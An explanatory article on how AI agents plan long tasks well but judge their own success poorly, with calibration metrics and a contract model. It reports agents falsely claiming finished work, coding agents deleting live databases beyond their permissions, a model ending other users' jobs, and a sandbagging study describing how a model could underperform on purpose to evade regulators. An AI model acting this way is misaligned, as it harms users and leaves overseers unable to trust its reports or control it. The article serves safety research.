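# Strong planning with weak self-knowledge in AI systems: the safety implications

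## Planning ability, self-knowledge and how each is measured

An AI agent is an AI model, today usually a large language model, that pursues a goal over many steps using tools such as a code editor, browser or database. Agents have become good at long tasks, but they are worse at judging which tasks they can do and whether they have done them. Some safety researchers consider this mismatch a hazard in itself.

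*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) describes an airline customer-service agent that told a customer it had updated a reservation and refunded 686 dollars to the customer's card, but the database held no record of either. The airline data come from tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks that a program grades by comparing the final state of the database with the correct one. The agents, built on eight models including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, mostly planned well enough to reach the correct final state, doing so in 1,404 of 1,797 airline runs. But 45% of the 393 failed runs ended with a message that the job was done. Advani calls this false success and points out that it does more damage than a crash or a refusal because the customer believes the problem is fixed, so nobody checks.

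Newer models also misreport what they have done in longer tasks. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents five file-review jobs, one of which was to read the code of a payments service and say whether it should ship. All the files fitted into each model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once), so the agents could have read everything. The researchers counted a file as touched if the agent had seen even one line unique to it. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file untouched in 68% of 1,140 runs, and in 53% of those incomplete runs they explicitly claimed to have read everything. Claude Fable 5 had the best record of the twelve models, touching every file in 47 of 100 runs, but it claimed a complete review in 39 of the other 53. Agents that made this false claim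 missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had touched every file.

An agent that gives a false report may still have been able to give a correct one. The record of which files the agent had opened was in its context, and Smyth and colleagues cite work suggesting that training can reward the appearance of success over honesty. Their test deliberately leaves intent aside and checks only whether the agent did the work it reported. To measure self-knowledge more directly, researchers usually ask a model for the probability that it will succeed, or has succeeded, and compare its answers with the results over many tasks. A model can be insincere about a probability too, but an error that persists over hundreds of tasks, with no reward for exaggeration, is easier to interpret as a misjudgement.

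### How long a task agents can finish

Planning ability is skill at choosing and carrying out a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. The term includes execution because researchers measure planning ability by success on multi-step tasks. The best-known measure is the time horizon used by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an agent is predicted to succeed with a given reliability. An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour is predicted to complete about half of the tasks that take an expert an hour.

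METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20, 2026. According to figures from The Information, repeated in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The doubling time is more certain than the horizons themselves. When *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but one plausible systematic error was enough to shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Human time also tracks difficulty for AI unevenly. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian,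 2026) recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, so a jump from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Most of these tasks have answers that a program can check, and on other work the agents look weaker. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, as Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group sets for employees. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons estimated from benchmark scores with ones that OpenAI and Google had measured on their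 own internal work. At 80% reliability, the benchmark-based figures were 33 and 41 times as long. So "a working week" applies to well-specified tasks with a checkable result, not to office work in general. Deciding whether one's own work is good enough also often takes judgement, which may partly explain why self-assessment has not kept pace.

An agent fails half of the tasks whose length matches its 50% horizon. The horizon doesn't show which tasks it fails, or whether the agent could have identified them.

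### What counts as self-knowledge of capability

Self-knowledge of capability is how accurately a model judges which tasks it can do and whether it has done them. It is measured from the model's confidence, which is the probability it gives to its own success. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) separates in-advance confidence, which a model gives before it attempts a task, from after-the-fact confidence, which it gives once it has an answer. A model can use the first to decide whether to start a task and the second to decide whether to hand over the result or check it again. On long tasks, Barkan and colleagues also asked for a new estimate after every tool call, that is, each time the agent had run a command or opened a file.

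Much of the literature treats all this as metacognition, the ability to monitor and regulate one's own thinking. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) finds no consensus on what the word means for language models, and some authors use it to mean just asking a model to reread its answer. Three related ideas are often confused with self-knowledge of capability.

Introspection is the concept closest to self-knowledge of capability. Liu and colleagues define it as gaining knowledge that originates in a system's internal states and that outside observers cannot reach. A model can estimate its own capability without such access. It may have learned from its training text that language models tend to fail at a certain sort of puzzle, or it may read in the log that its last three attempts crashed, and lower its estimate accordingly. An outsider with the same text and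 log could make the same forecast. Introspection alone is also not enough for self-knowledge of capability. Researchers have found that models can sometimes detect a concept that someone has injected into their internal activity, but this ability alone would not let a model judge whether its bug fix works.

Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and where it is running, such as that it is a language model made by a certain company or that the current conversation is a test. Barkan and colleagues cite work by Laine and colleagues on whether models have this knowledge. It can help an agent forecast its own success, since an agent that knows it has no internet connection should expect to fail at a task that needs one. But an agent can recognise its surroundings perfectly and still be 90% confident that a program will run when it won't.

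Factual knowledge is distinct from both planning ability and self-knowledge. A model can memorize a programming library's manual and still misjudge whether it can build a working application with that library, because long tasks often fail through a mistake at a middle step rather than a missing fact. Research on whether models "know what they know" does study self-assessment, but mostly on single questions. A model that accurately predicts which quiz questions it will get right may not be able to predict whether it will complete a software engineering task of forty steps.

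### Four combinations, and two reverse cases

Planning ability and self-knowledge can vary separately. An agent that is strong in both finishes most of what it starts and passes the rest to a human. One that is weak in both fails often and misreports its failures, but its users will soon learn to check everything. A weak planner with good self-knowledge solves few tasks but can tell which ones, so users can safely leave those to it. A strong planner with poor self-knowledge succeeds often enough that its users may stop checking its work, and when it fails, its report looks the same as a report of success.

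Writers who describe "the reverse" of a strong planner that overrates itself can mean either of two things. One is a strong planner that underrates itself. Its self-knowledge is still poor, so it asks for help it does not need or turns down work it could do, and anyone who relies on its own forecasts will underestimate it. The other is a weak planner that judges its own abilities accurately. Training that raises confidence would help the first model but make the second overconfident.

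Both cases occur in practice. Among the studies that Liu and colleagues survey, one found models underconfident on a coaching task, while another found them largely overconfident across several tasks. Barkan and colleagues found every model they tested overconfident about its coding. Except for Claude models, newer and larger models were generally no better at telling which tasks they could do, so a model's self-knowledge does not necessarily improve with its ability.

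### Scoring confidence: ten tasks, five solved

"Good self-knowledge" covers two properties, calibration and discrimination, and a model can have one without the other. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its actual success rate, so it solves 70% of the tasks to which it assigns 70% confidence. A model discriminates well if it assigns higher confidence to tasks it will solve than to tasks it will fail.

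Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks and solves five, as one might expect at its 50% horizon. Three forecasters, which could be three versions of the agent's own self-assessment, each give every task a probability of success. Forecaster A gives every task 0.9, and Forecaster B gives every task 0.5. Forecaster C gives 0.9 to the five tasks the agent solves and 0.7 to the five it fails.

| Forecaster | Confidence on solved tasks | Confidence on failed tasks | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
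|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.41 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 1.0 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration, and lower is better. One sorts the tasks into groups with similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and success rate in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its share of the tasks:

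$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{g} \frac{n_g}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{confidence}_g - \text{success rate}_g\,\bigr|$$

where $n_g$ is the number of tasks in group $g$ and $N$ is the number of all tasks. A has a single group, with confidence 0.9 and success rate 0.5, so the error is 0.4. B's single group has no gap. C has two groups. In the 0.9 group the agent solves everything, a gap of 0.1, and in the 0.7 group it solves nothing, a gap of 0.7. The average is 0.4, exactly as bad as A.

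Barkan and colleagues report a simpler figure, overconfidence, which is average confidence minus the success rate. It is 0.4 for A, 0 for B and 0.3 for C. C's overconfidence is lower than its ECE because its forecasts are slightly too low on the solved tasks and far too high on the failed ones, and these errors partly cancel when their signs are kept. ECE also has a weakness, because it depends on how the forecasts are grouped. Putting all ten of C's forecasts into one group running from 0.5 to 1 lowers its ECE from 0.4 to 0.3.

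The Brier score is the average squared distance between the forecast $p_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 for a solved task and 0 for a failed one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower scores are again better. A scores 0.01 on each solved task and 0.81 on each failed one, which averages 0.41. B scores 0.25 on every task. C scores 0.01 and 0.49, which also averages 0.25.

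Splitting the Brier score into its parts explains the tie. The score equals a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for discrimination, plus a term for how unpredictable the outcomes are overall, which is 0.25 for every forecaster here. The penalty and credit are both 0 for B and both 0.25 for C, so they cancel in each case. As a result, the overall score is the same for B, which has learned nothing about the individual tasks, and C, which has sorted them perfectly.

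AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination alone. It is the probability that a randomly chosen solved task has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failed one, counting ties as half. Five solved and five failed tasks make 25 such pairs. For A and B, every pair is a tie, so both score 0.5, which is chance level. For C, the solved task has the higher confidence in all 25, so the score is 1.0.

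Only C's forecasts show a user which tasks to check. B is perfectly calibrated, but it gives every task the same forecast. C's errors are also easier to correct. Someone with a record of past results can read C's 0.9 as "almost certain" and its 0.7 as "almost certainly not", and both ECE and the Brier score drop to zero. The same correction would only turn A into B, because A also gives every task the same forecast.

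Calibration still matters when an agent acts on its own forecasts. If each solved task earns a dollar and each failed one loses a dollar, a task is worth attempting whenever its chance of success is above one half. An agent using C's uncorrected forecasts would attempt all ten tasks and end with nothing, while an agent that skipped the five hopeless ones would earn five dollars. C ranks the tasks perfectly, but the agent doesn't benefit because C's forecasts for the hopeless tasks are also above one half. A correction fitted to one set of tasks may also not hold for the next, which is a worry for agents that people keep giving longer and more unusual work.

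Two models' AUROC scores are comparable only if the models were tested on similar mixtures of tasks, because it is easier to score well on a mixture of trivial and impossible tasks than on a set of tasks that all look alike. A model's skill at the task can also affect how well its confidence appears to separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Psychologists try to remove that influence with the M-ratio, which divides the sensitivity of a person's confidence by their sensitivity in the task itself. A value of 1 means that the person's confidence uses all the evidence behind their answer. But as Liu and colleagues note, such measures typically need constrained answer formats or an outside judgement of correctness, which makes them awkward to use for open-ended work.

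### Where the question comes from

Ji, Grossmann and Karimi (2026), in *Metacognition Should Be the Scientific Framework for Bounded and Effective Self-Governance*, trace this vocabulary to the psychologist John Flavell in 1979 and to Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens in 1990. Nelson and Narens, who studied human memory, described the mind as working on two levels, one that does the task and one that watches and directs it. Monitoring is the flow of information from the first level to the second, and control is the flow of instructions back. For example, a student is monitoring when she senses that she has not yet learned a word, and exercising control when she goes back to study it.

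In an agent, monitoring means judging its own performance, and control means changing what it does because of that judgement. The agent might stop, check again, or escalate, which means passing the decision to a human or a stronger system. Each can fail without the other. An agent may estimate its chance of success at 20% and continue anyway, and a rule that makes it stop after fifty steps changes its behaviour without any self-assessment. Calibration and AUROC measure only monitoring. Ji and colleagues caution that, for AI, these borrowed terms should refer to functions a system performs and carry no claim about consciousness.

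The starting point for language models is *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a 2022 paper by Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic. They found that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions in the right format. To measure after-the-fact confidence on open questions, they had a model propose an answer and then give the probability that it was true. They also trained models to predict whether they knew the answer before proposing one. These predictions were good and partly generalized to new kinds of question, though they were less well calibrated there. Self-evaluation improved with model size, which left some hope that weak self-knowledge would become less of a problem as models grew.

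Later work has complicated that hope. Barkan and colleagues tested models on programming instead of questions, including tasks with dozens of tool calls, and found that larger and newer models did not reliably show better discrimination. Liu and colleagues describe evidence that reinforcement learning from human feedback, the step that turns a raw language model into an assistant, can alter a model's internal uncertainty and how that uncertainty relates to its outputs. They also report a study in which long chains of reasoning improved performance but made self-assessment worse. They find that even when a model has information that predicts its own failure, it often does not adjust its behaviour.

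## The argument that the mismatch is dangerous, and the objections

The case for treating this mismatch as a hazard joins claims about how people use agents to claims about the agents themselves:

1. People give agents that plan well long tasks and real permissions, such as write access to a live database.
2. On these tasks the agent often decides for itself whether to start, go on, stop or ask.
3. Those decisions follow the agent's estimate of its chance of success.
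4. The estimate is too high on average, and it separates successes from failures poorly.
5. A failed action can cost far more than a declined one.

If all five hold, agents will attempt tasks that go badly wrong, which they would have declined or asked about if they had judged themselves accurately. This can happen even if the agent has no bad goals. Better planning alone may not help, because people give more work and access to an agent that has done well so far.

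### How much agents decide for themselves

Some of the best data on delegation come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which draws on millions of interactions with the company's models. In Claude Code, its coding agent, users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without step-by-step approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this rose to over 40%. The longest stretches of uninterrupted work (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was smooth across model releases, which suggests that it came partly from users' growing trust and not only from better models.

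Most runs were much shorter, with a median of about 45 seconds. Experienced users also interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users, so many had switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in. Long unsupervised runs were rare in early 2026, but Anthropic expected them to become more common as agents spread beyond software engineering.

The same data support the claim that agents make many of these decisions themselves. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and it stopped itself more often than humans interrupted it. Anthropic takes this as a sign of some calibration, but warns that the agent may be stopping at the wrong moments or asking unnecessary questions. Among outside companies' agents built on Anthropic's models, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks had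 some human involvement, compared with 67% on complex tasks, where an agent is probably most likely to fail.

Experiments by Barkan and colleagues support the two premises about estimates. Models' choices were roughly rational given their own forecasts, but the forecasts were too high. One might object that nobody asks a coding agent for a probability mid-task, and that the number it gives when asked may not drive its behaviour. If so, an agent that continues regardless of its estimate is still a hazard, but improving the estimate won't stop it.

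Recent accidents suggest how much damage a failure can do. On April 24, 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* (2026), the agent was working in a test environment when it hit a credential problem, which it tried to fix by deleting some stored data, using a digital key it found in an unrelated file. The storage turned out to hold the live database, and the deletion took nine seconds. OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) records a similar case, in which Claude Code wiped a founder's production systems and their backups during a server migration.

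In both cases, asking the owner would have taken only a few minutes. But neither accident was purely a failure of self-knowledge. PocketOS's hosting company, Railway, allowed the deletion without confirmation, and the backups were stored so close to the database that they were deleted with it. When the founder, Jer Crane, asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed and had not understood the command. This is weak evidence about what went wrong, because a model asked to explain a disaster tends to produce an apology that fits the question.

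### The contract model

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do LLMs know what they're capable of?*, turned the premises about estimates and costs into a small mathematical model. They published it in July 2025, some months before their paper on the same subject. An agent receives offers of contracts, one at a time, and accepts or declines each. Success on an accepted contract brings a reward $r$, failure brings a cost $c$, and declining brings nothing. If the agent's true chance of success on a task is $p$, accepting it is worth on average

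$$p\,r - (1-p)\,c$$

This is above zero when $p\,r + p\,c > c$, so the agent should accept only if

$$p > \frac{c}{r+c}$$

When a failure does as much harm as a success does good, this gives the threshold of one half from the ten-task example. When a failure does nine times as much harm, the threshold is 0.9. The more harmful failure is, the surer the agent has to be, and the more the outcome depends on whether its very high confidence figures are accurate.

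Over a whole stream of offers, the expected profit per offer is

$$E[\text{profit}] = r\,f\,\text{TPR} - c\,(1-f)\,\text{FPR}$$

Here $f$ is the share of offered tasks that the agent can solve. TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of solvable tasks that it accepts, and FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of unsolvable tasks that it accepts. $f\,\text{TPR}$ is therefore the share of all offers that end in a reward, and $(1-f)\,\text{FPR}$ is the share that end in a penalty. Planning ability enters the formula through $f$, and self-knowledge through the two rates.

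Barkan and colleagues calculated the rates from models' stated chances of solving Python coding tasks. The researchers, not the models, decided which tasks counted as accepted by applying the threshold to these estimates, so each model's skill at weighing risks didn't affect the result. They set $r$ and $c$ to 1 and weighted the tasks so that every model could solve exactly half, which reduces the formula to half the difference between TPR and FPR.

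GPT-4.1 earned nothing when its confidence estimates were taken at face value. It was so overconfident that every task cleared the threshold of one half, so both rates were 1 and it failed on half of its contracts. Given the model's actual results, the most profitable threshold would have been 0.97, which would have raised the profit to about 0.1. A model with perfect self-knowledge would have accepted all the solvable tasks and no others, for a profit of 0.5.

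Correcting for overconfidence therefore recovered only a fifth of the available profit. The rest was lost to poor discrimination between solvable and unsolvable tasks. Even at the best threshold, GPT-4.1 would have accepted solvable tasks at a rate only about 20 percentage points higher than unsolvable ones. When confidence estimates were taken at face value, Llama 3 70B, the least capable model in the comparison, earned the highest profit because it was less overconfident than the others.

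In the model, self-knowledge matters less when an agent can solve nearly every task it is offered, because accepting them all is close to the best policy. It also matters less when the agent can solve almost none, because it should then decline them all. Even with the corrected threshold, the tested models did significantly better than chance only in a fairly narrow band between these extremes. The argument therefore applies mostly to tasks near the limit of an agent's ability.

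Barkan and colleagues use this to model an AI that acquires resources, so in their setting higher profit can mean higher risk. The algebra is the same when the profit goes to an honest user.

### When the stronger planner earns less

Suppose each success earns a reward of 1 and each failure loses $c$. An agent that can solve 80% of its tasks and attempts all of them has both rates equal to 1 and earns an average of $0.8 - 0.2c$ per task. An agent that can solve only 50%, but knows which ones and attempts only those, earns an average of 0.5 per task regardless of $c$.

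| Cost of one failure | Solves 80%, attempts everything | Solves 50%, attempts only those |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 10 | −1.2 | 0.5 |

The stronger planner earns less than the weaker agent once the penalty for a failure exceeds 1.5 times the reward for a success. This generously assumes that the weaker agent selects tasks perfectly, and GPT-4.1 came nowhere near doing so. But when the penalty is large, a weaker agent can come out ahead without perfect selection. Even an agent that declines every offer, and so earns zero, does better than the stronger planner once the penalty exceeds 4 times the reward.

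A small error in an agent's estimate of its own reliability becomes much larger over a long task. Suppose a job has 20 steps that must all succeed, and the agent has an independent 95% chance of success on each. Its chance of finishing the job is $0.95^{20}$, or 36%. If it estimates its reliability per step at 99%, it will forecast a chance of $0.99^{20}$, or 82%. An error of four percentage points per step becomes an error of 46 points for the whole job. If success gains 1 and failure loses 1, the forecast implies an average gain of 0.64 from accepting the job, but the actual average is a loss of 0.28.

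Real agents are not quite like this, because they can notice a bad step and repair it. An agent that caught and fixed half of its errors would have an effective reliability of 97.5% per step and would finish about 60% of such jobs. But noticing its own errors is a form of self-knowledge, so weak self-knowledge can lower an agent's success rate as well as the accuracy of the forecast.

### If planners become nearly perfect

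As Barkan and colleagues acknowledge, an agent that succeeds at everything cannot be overconfident, because full confidence is then correct. Self-knowledge also matters less for an agent that comes close to that standard. An agent that attempts everything and solves 95% of its tasks does worse than one that attempts only the 50% it can solve only when the loss from a failure is more than 9 times the reward for a success. At a 99% success rate, the loss must be more than 49 times the reward.

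This objection works if tasks and stakes stay the same as agents improve. But people give better agents longer tasks, and a longer time horizon only raises the task length at which an agent fails half the time. The stakes probably rise too. When Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it described the model as its best aligned so far and also as the one that posed the greatest alignment-related risk. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026) quotes the company's explanation, which compares the model to a careful, seasoned mountain guide who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice would, because the seasoned guide leads harder climbs in more remote places.

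Anthropic's system card for the model (2026), which reports its safety tests, describes what happened in internal use. Staff gave the model broader access than its predecessors and checked on it less often. It acted recklessly less often than earlier models, but the consequences tended to be worse when it did. In one incident, a researcher asked an early version to end a single evaluation job, and it ended all similar jobs for all users, despite specific warnings to be careful.

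These incidents are better evidence about the stakes than about self-knowledge. Anthropic describes them as reckless attempts to finish a task, and its analysis of the model's internal activity suggests that the model often registered that it was breaking a rule as it did so. If so, the model was ignoring a limit more than misjudging its ability.

In the contract model, an agent that attempts everything has an average loss from failures of $(1-f)\,c$. Cutting the failure rate from 20% to 2% therefore leaves this average unchanged if the cost of each failure rises tenfold. Whether the failure rate falls faster than the cost per failure rises depends on how the agent is used. A company can expect the objection to hold if it keeps its agent on routine bug fixes, but not if it moves the agent to live infrastructure.

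### Checks from outside the agent

A rule that every deletion needs a human's approval protects the database however confident the agent is. Developers now use separate AI classifiers to review an agent's actions. Anthropic's engineers describe one in Claude Code's auto mode, which they tuned to catch overeager behaviour and honest mistakes. Their examples include an agent that was told to "clean up old branches" of a code project and issued a command to delete every branch on the shared server that matched a pattern. The classifier would block this because the request was vague and the deletion irreversible. It would do so whether the agent was careless, mistaken or malicious, which is an advantage over any method that relies on the agent's own judgement.

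Such checks need not be very intrusive. Cursor's classifier reviews only actions that aren't on its lists of permitted commands and don't run in its sandbox (a sealed-off area where mistakes do no harm). It blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews and sends the agent an explanation, and the agent can often find a safer route. Users are interrupted in only about 7% of chats in this mode.

However, these classifiers look for dangerous actions, and much of the harm from misplaced confidence involves none. The airline agent that reported a refund it had never made did not run a forbidden command, and neither does an agent that approves a payments service for release after reading half of the files. A program can catch such errors only if someone has already written a test for the right result, and long, open-ended tasks often have no such test.

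Human review can only partly fill the gap, because people cannot recheck everything and they choose what to check partly by how sure the model sounds. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication* (2025) argues that people who take advice from a model need to know its uncertainty to judge when they can rely on it. If the model's stated confidence is misleading, reviewers will be partly misled about what to check. Anthropic treats an agent's ability to recognise its own uncertainty as a complement to permissions and oversight. Outside checks are the better tool for actions that are few, recognisable and hard to undo, but they are much less effective against wrong work that looks finished.

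### Mistakes that someone can undo

Most of what agents do is far less serious than deleting a database. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls by other companies' agents, Anthropic classed only 0.8% as irreversible. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. Claude did the classifying and could not see every safeguard or consequence. Even so, the figures suggest that a single wrong guess by a typical agent is unlikely to be disastrous.

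The famous accidents were also less severe than they first appeared. Live Science reports that Railway restored PocketOS's data. Ticong (2026), in *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After 'Guessing Instead Of Verifying'*, describes a similar case from 2025, in which an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a live database. Replit's chief executive later said that data had been recovered too.

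But restoring the data did not undo all the harm. PocketOS's customers lost reservations and new signups, and some could not find the records of people who had come to pick up their cars. The company had begun to rebuild what it could from payment records, calendars and emails. Its data survived because Railway kept separate disaster backups, not because the agent had chosen an action it knew to be reversible.

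The small share of calls that are irreversible also understates how likely a long task is to include one. If 0.8% of calls were irreversible and they occurred at random, an agent making 100 calls would have a 55% chance of making at least one irreversible call. In practice, these calls probably cluster in certain jobs, and many are harmless, such as Anthropic's example of an email to a customer.

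Reversibility also doesn't help until someone notices the mistake. A user who believes a false report of success has no reason to undo anything, and a wrong figure can spread to other documents while the original remains easy to correct. So when a system is poor at judging afterward whether it succeeded, some errors that could have been reversed will last.

### Poor self-knowledge as an accidental safeguard

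Another objection is that, even if the premises are true, the mismatch is not bad on balance, because overconfidence also hinders people who misuse agents and agents that might have bad goals of their own. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attackers who used Claude against technology companies and government agencies. Claude frequently overstated what it had found, claiming to have obtained credentials that did not work and presenting publicly available information as critical discoveries. The attackers had to check every result, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. This slowed them down, but they still got into some of their targets.

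Barkan and colleagues studied sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. A model might have a reason to sandbag if, for example, a law restricted any model that scored above a certain level. To escape the restriction without raising suspicion, the model would aim for a score just below that level, so it would need to predict which questions it would get right.

Nobody asked the models to cheat. The researchers took each model's stated chance of solving each coding question, calculated which questions it would fail on purpose, and checked how many of the remaining questions it had really solved. They tried two strategies:

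- **The model sees all the questions in advance.** It ranks them by confidence and answers the easiest ones honestly until its expected score reaches the target. It fails the rest on purpose.
- **The model sees one question at a time.** It fails each one on purpose with a probability that brings its expected chance of a correct answer down to the target.

Overconfidence makes a model miss its target score under both strategies. For example, a model might be able to solve half of the questions but give itself a 90% chance on each one. If it aims for a score of 40% with the one-at-a-time strategy, it answers honestly 44% of the time, because 0.44 × 0.9 is about 0.4. But it solves only half of the questions it tries, so it scores 22%.

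In the simulation, the target was GPT-4.1's score, and an alarm went off if a model scored below Llama Scout's honest score, the lowest of any model on these coding questions. Every model set off the alarm under both strategies. Claude Opus 4, one of the strongest models, scored well below both Llama Scout and GPT-4o mini. A regulator who saw a leading model do that badly would know something was wrong.

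The model undershoots its target only if the test contains questions it cannot solve. A model that can solve every question, and knows it, can hit its target exactly. Earlier work by van der Weij and colleagues found that models can come fairly close under those conditions. Barkan and colleagues therefore recommend that tests used for regulation include extremely hard questions. They also recommend giving the model as little information as possible that could reveal its overconfidence.

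This safeguard may not last. When the researchers gave each model a target of 70% of its own true score, newer and more capable Claude models tended to come closer to it, though GPT and Llama models showed no such trend. A human accomplice with records of a model's past results could help it hit its target even if its self-knowledge were poor. Future models may also learn to discount their own confidence, since their training text will probably include research on how overconfident language models are. The third model in the post suggests, in general terms, that better self-knowledge would also help a misaligned AI evade human oversight. In their later paper, Barkan and colleagues conclude that poor self-knowledge limits several such risks for now, but that calibration could improve quickly.

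The objection is right that better self-knowledge has drawbacks, but it is less convincing as a reason to leave the mismatch in place. The protection it provides shrinks as models improve, and the mismatch harms honest users whenever their agents wrongly accept a task.

### Whether better self-knowledge would help on balance

Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *Imagining and building wise machines*, expect better self-knowledge to make AI safer. They think the main risk at present is that systems people rely on will fail, as with a shoddy surgical robot or bad tax advice. A system with well-calibrated confidence could be most cautious where it is most likely to fail, and one with an accurate model of itself could predict some of its failures. The paper is an opinion article that reasons largely by analogy with human wisdom, so it offers a hypothesis rather than measured evidence.

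Seth Herd, a researcher with a background in cognitive neuroscience, makes a bolder case in *Human-like metacognitive skills will reduce LLM slop and aid alignment and capabilities* (2026). These skills include double-checking doubtful steps and judging how much effort a question deserves, and knowing one's own capabilities is only a small part of them. Herd sees two benefits for alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

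AI companies plan to use AI systems to help solve the alignment problem, and these systems may produce what Herd calls slop, meaning persuasive work that contains errors. If models become better at complex reasoning but no better at spotting their own mistakes, researchers will find the mistakes harder to detect and may build on them. Herd thinks disaster could well happen this way, without any AI scheming.

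The other concerns behaviour. A model that reviews its own decisions might notice that rigging a software test goes against most of its training and instructions, and stop before doing it. Herd compares this with people who feel an urge to punch someone and catch themselves. Such a check could make a mostly well-behaved model more consistent, though it would not give a model good values.

Herd acknowledges that error-catching skills also make a system more capable, which would speed up the development of dangerous AI, and that they would help a misaligned system pursue the wrong goals more competently. Herd leans towards thinking that the benefits outweigh these harms, provided that metacognition improves faster than other abilities, but does not claim to know.

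Readers of the post also objected that models flatter and mislead partly because training rewards answers that people like, and that better metacognition would not change that reward. Herd agreed that chatbots would go on flattering people, but expected agents that do real work to face more pressure to be right. That seems plausible for programming, where errors are soon noticed, but less so for alignment research, where they may go unnoticed for years. Another reader asked whether developers could train for capability while limiting metacognition, and pointed to mathematical systems that are very capable but seem to have little self-awareness. Herd thinks that this might work up to about human level, but that an agent needs to understand its own abilities to do anything difficult.

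Users can get some of the benefit without changing the agent. In the contract model, a user with records of GPT-4.1's past results could set the threshold at 0.97 on its behalf. The agent would learn nothing about itself, so a misaligned one would gain nothing, although a criminal could keep the same records. But this raises the profit only from zero to 0.1. Getting the other 0.4 requires a model that is better at telling the tasks it can do from those it can't, and a misaligned model could use that ability too.

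## How well agents forecast their own success on coding tasks

Self-knowledge of capability is easiest to measure in coding, because tests quickly show whether a program works. The two most detailed studies are the December 2025 paper by Barkan and colleagues and *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* by Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026). Newer models have replaced those tested in these papers, but several studies from the second half of 2026 show what has changed.

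### Forecasts before any code

Barkan and colleagues started with 1,140 tasks from BigCodeBench, a benchmark whose tasks each require a single Python function. They showed a model the task and had it reply only with a percentage, its estimated chance of solving the task in one attempt. They warned it that failing after predicting success would be a very serious mistake. In a separate conversation, the model wrote the function, and tests checked whether it worked. The researchers turned off the hidden reasoning that some models do before they answer, because a model could otherwise have used it to solve the task before giving its estimate.

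Every model tested, from the Llama, GPT and Claude families, overestimated its success rate. Most could still tell solvable tasks from unsolvable ones better than chance.

### Nine contracts in a row

In the second experiment, each model received nine coding contracts, one at a time. Each contract paid one dollar for a working function and charged one dollar for a faulty one. The model stated its chance of success on each contract before accepting or declining it. It could see all the earlier contracts, code and results, and its prompt included an instruction to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence.

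Half of the contracts were solvable. The researchers used 271 tasks that all the original models had solved and 193 that all of them had failed, leaving out the 676 tasks on which the models' results differed. They built one sequence for each of the 512 possible orders of solvable and unsolvable contracts. Because of how the tasks were selected, a model could do well by identifying tasks that are hard for any model, without any information about its own abilities.

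GPT-4.1's forecasts and acceptance rate hardly changed over the nine contracts, and its profit stayed around zero. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting only about half of the contracts, the same share as a perfect forecaster, and its profit rose. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more with experience, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model.

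Even so, no model lowered its average forecast to the true success rate of 50%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet got no better at ranking the tasks by how likely it was to succeed. At these stakes, declining half of the contracts at random would still earn nothing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made money because it became more selective and began to act on differences between its forecasts that had existed from the start.

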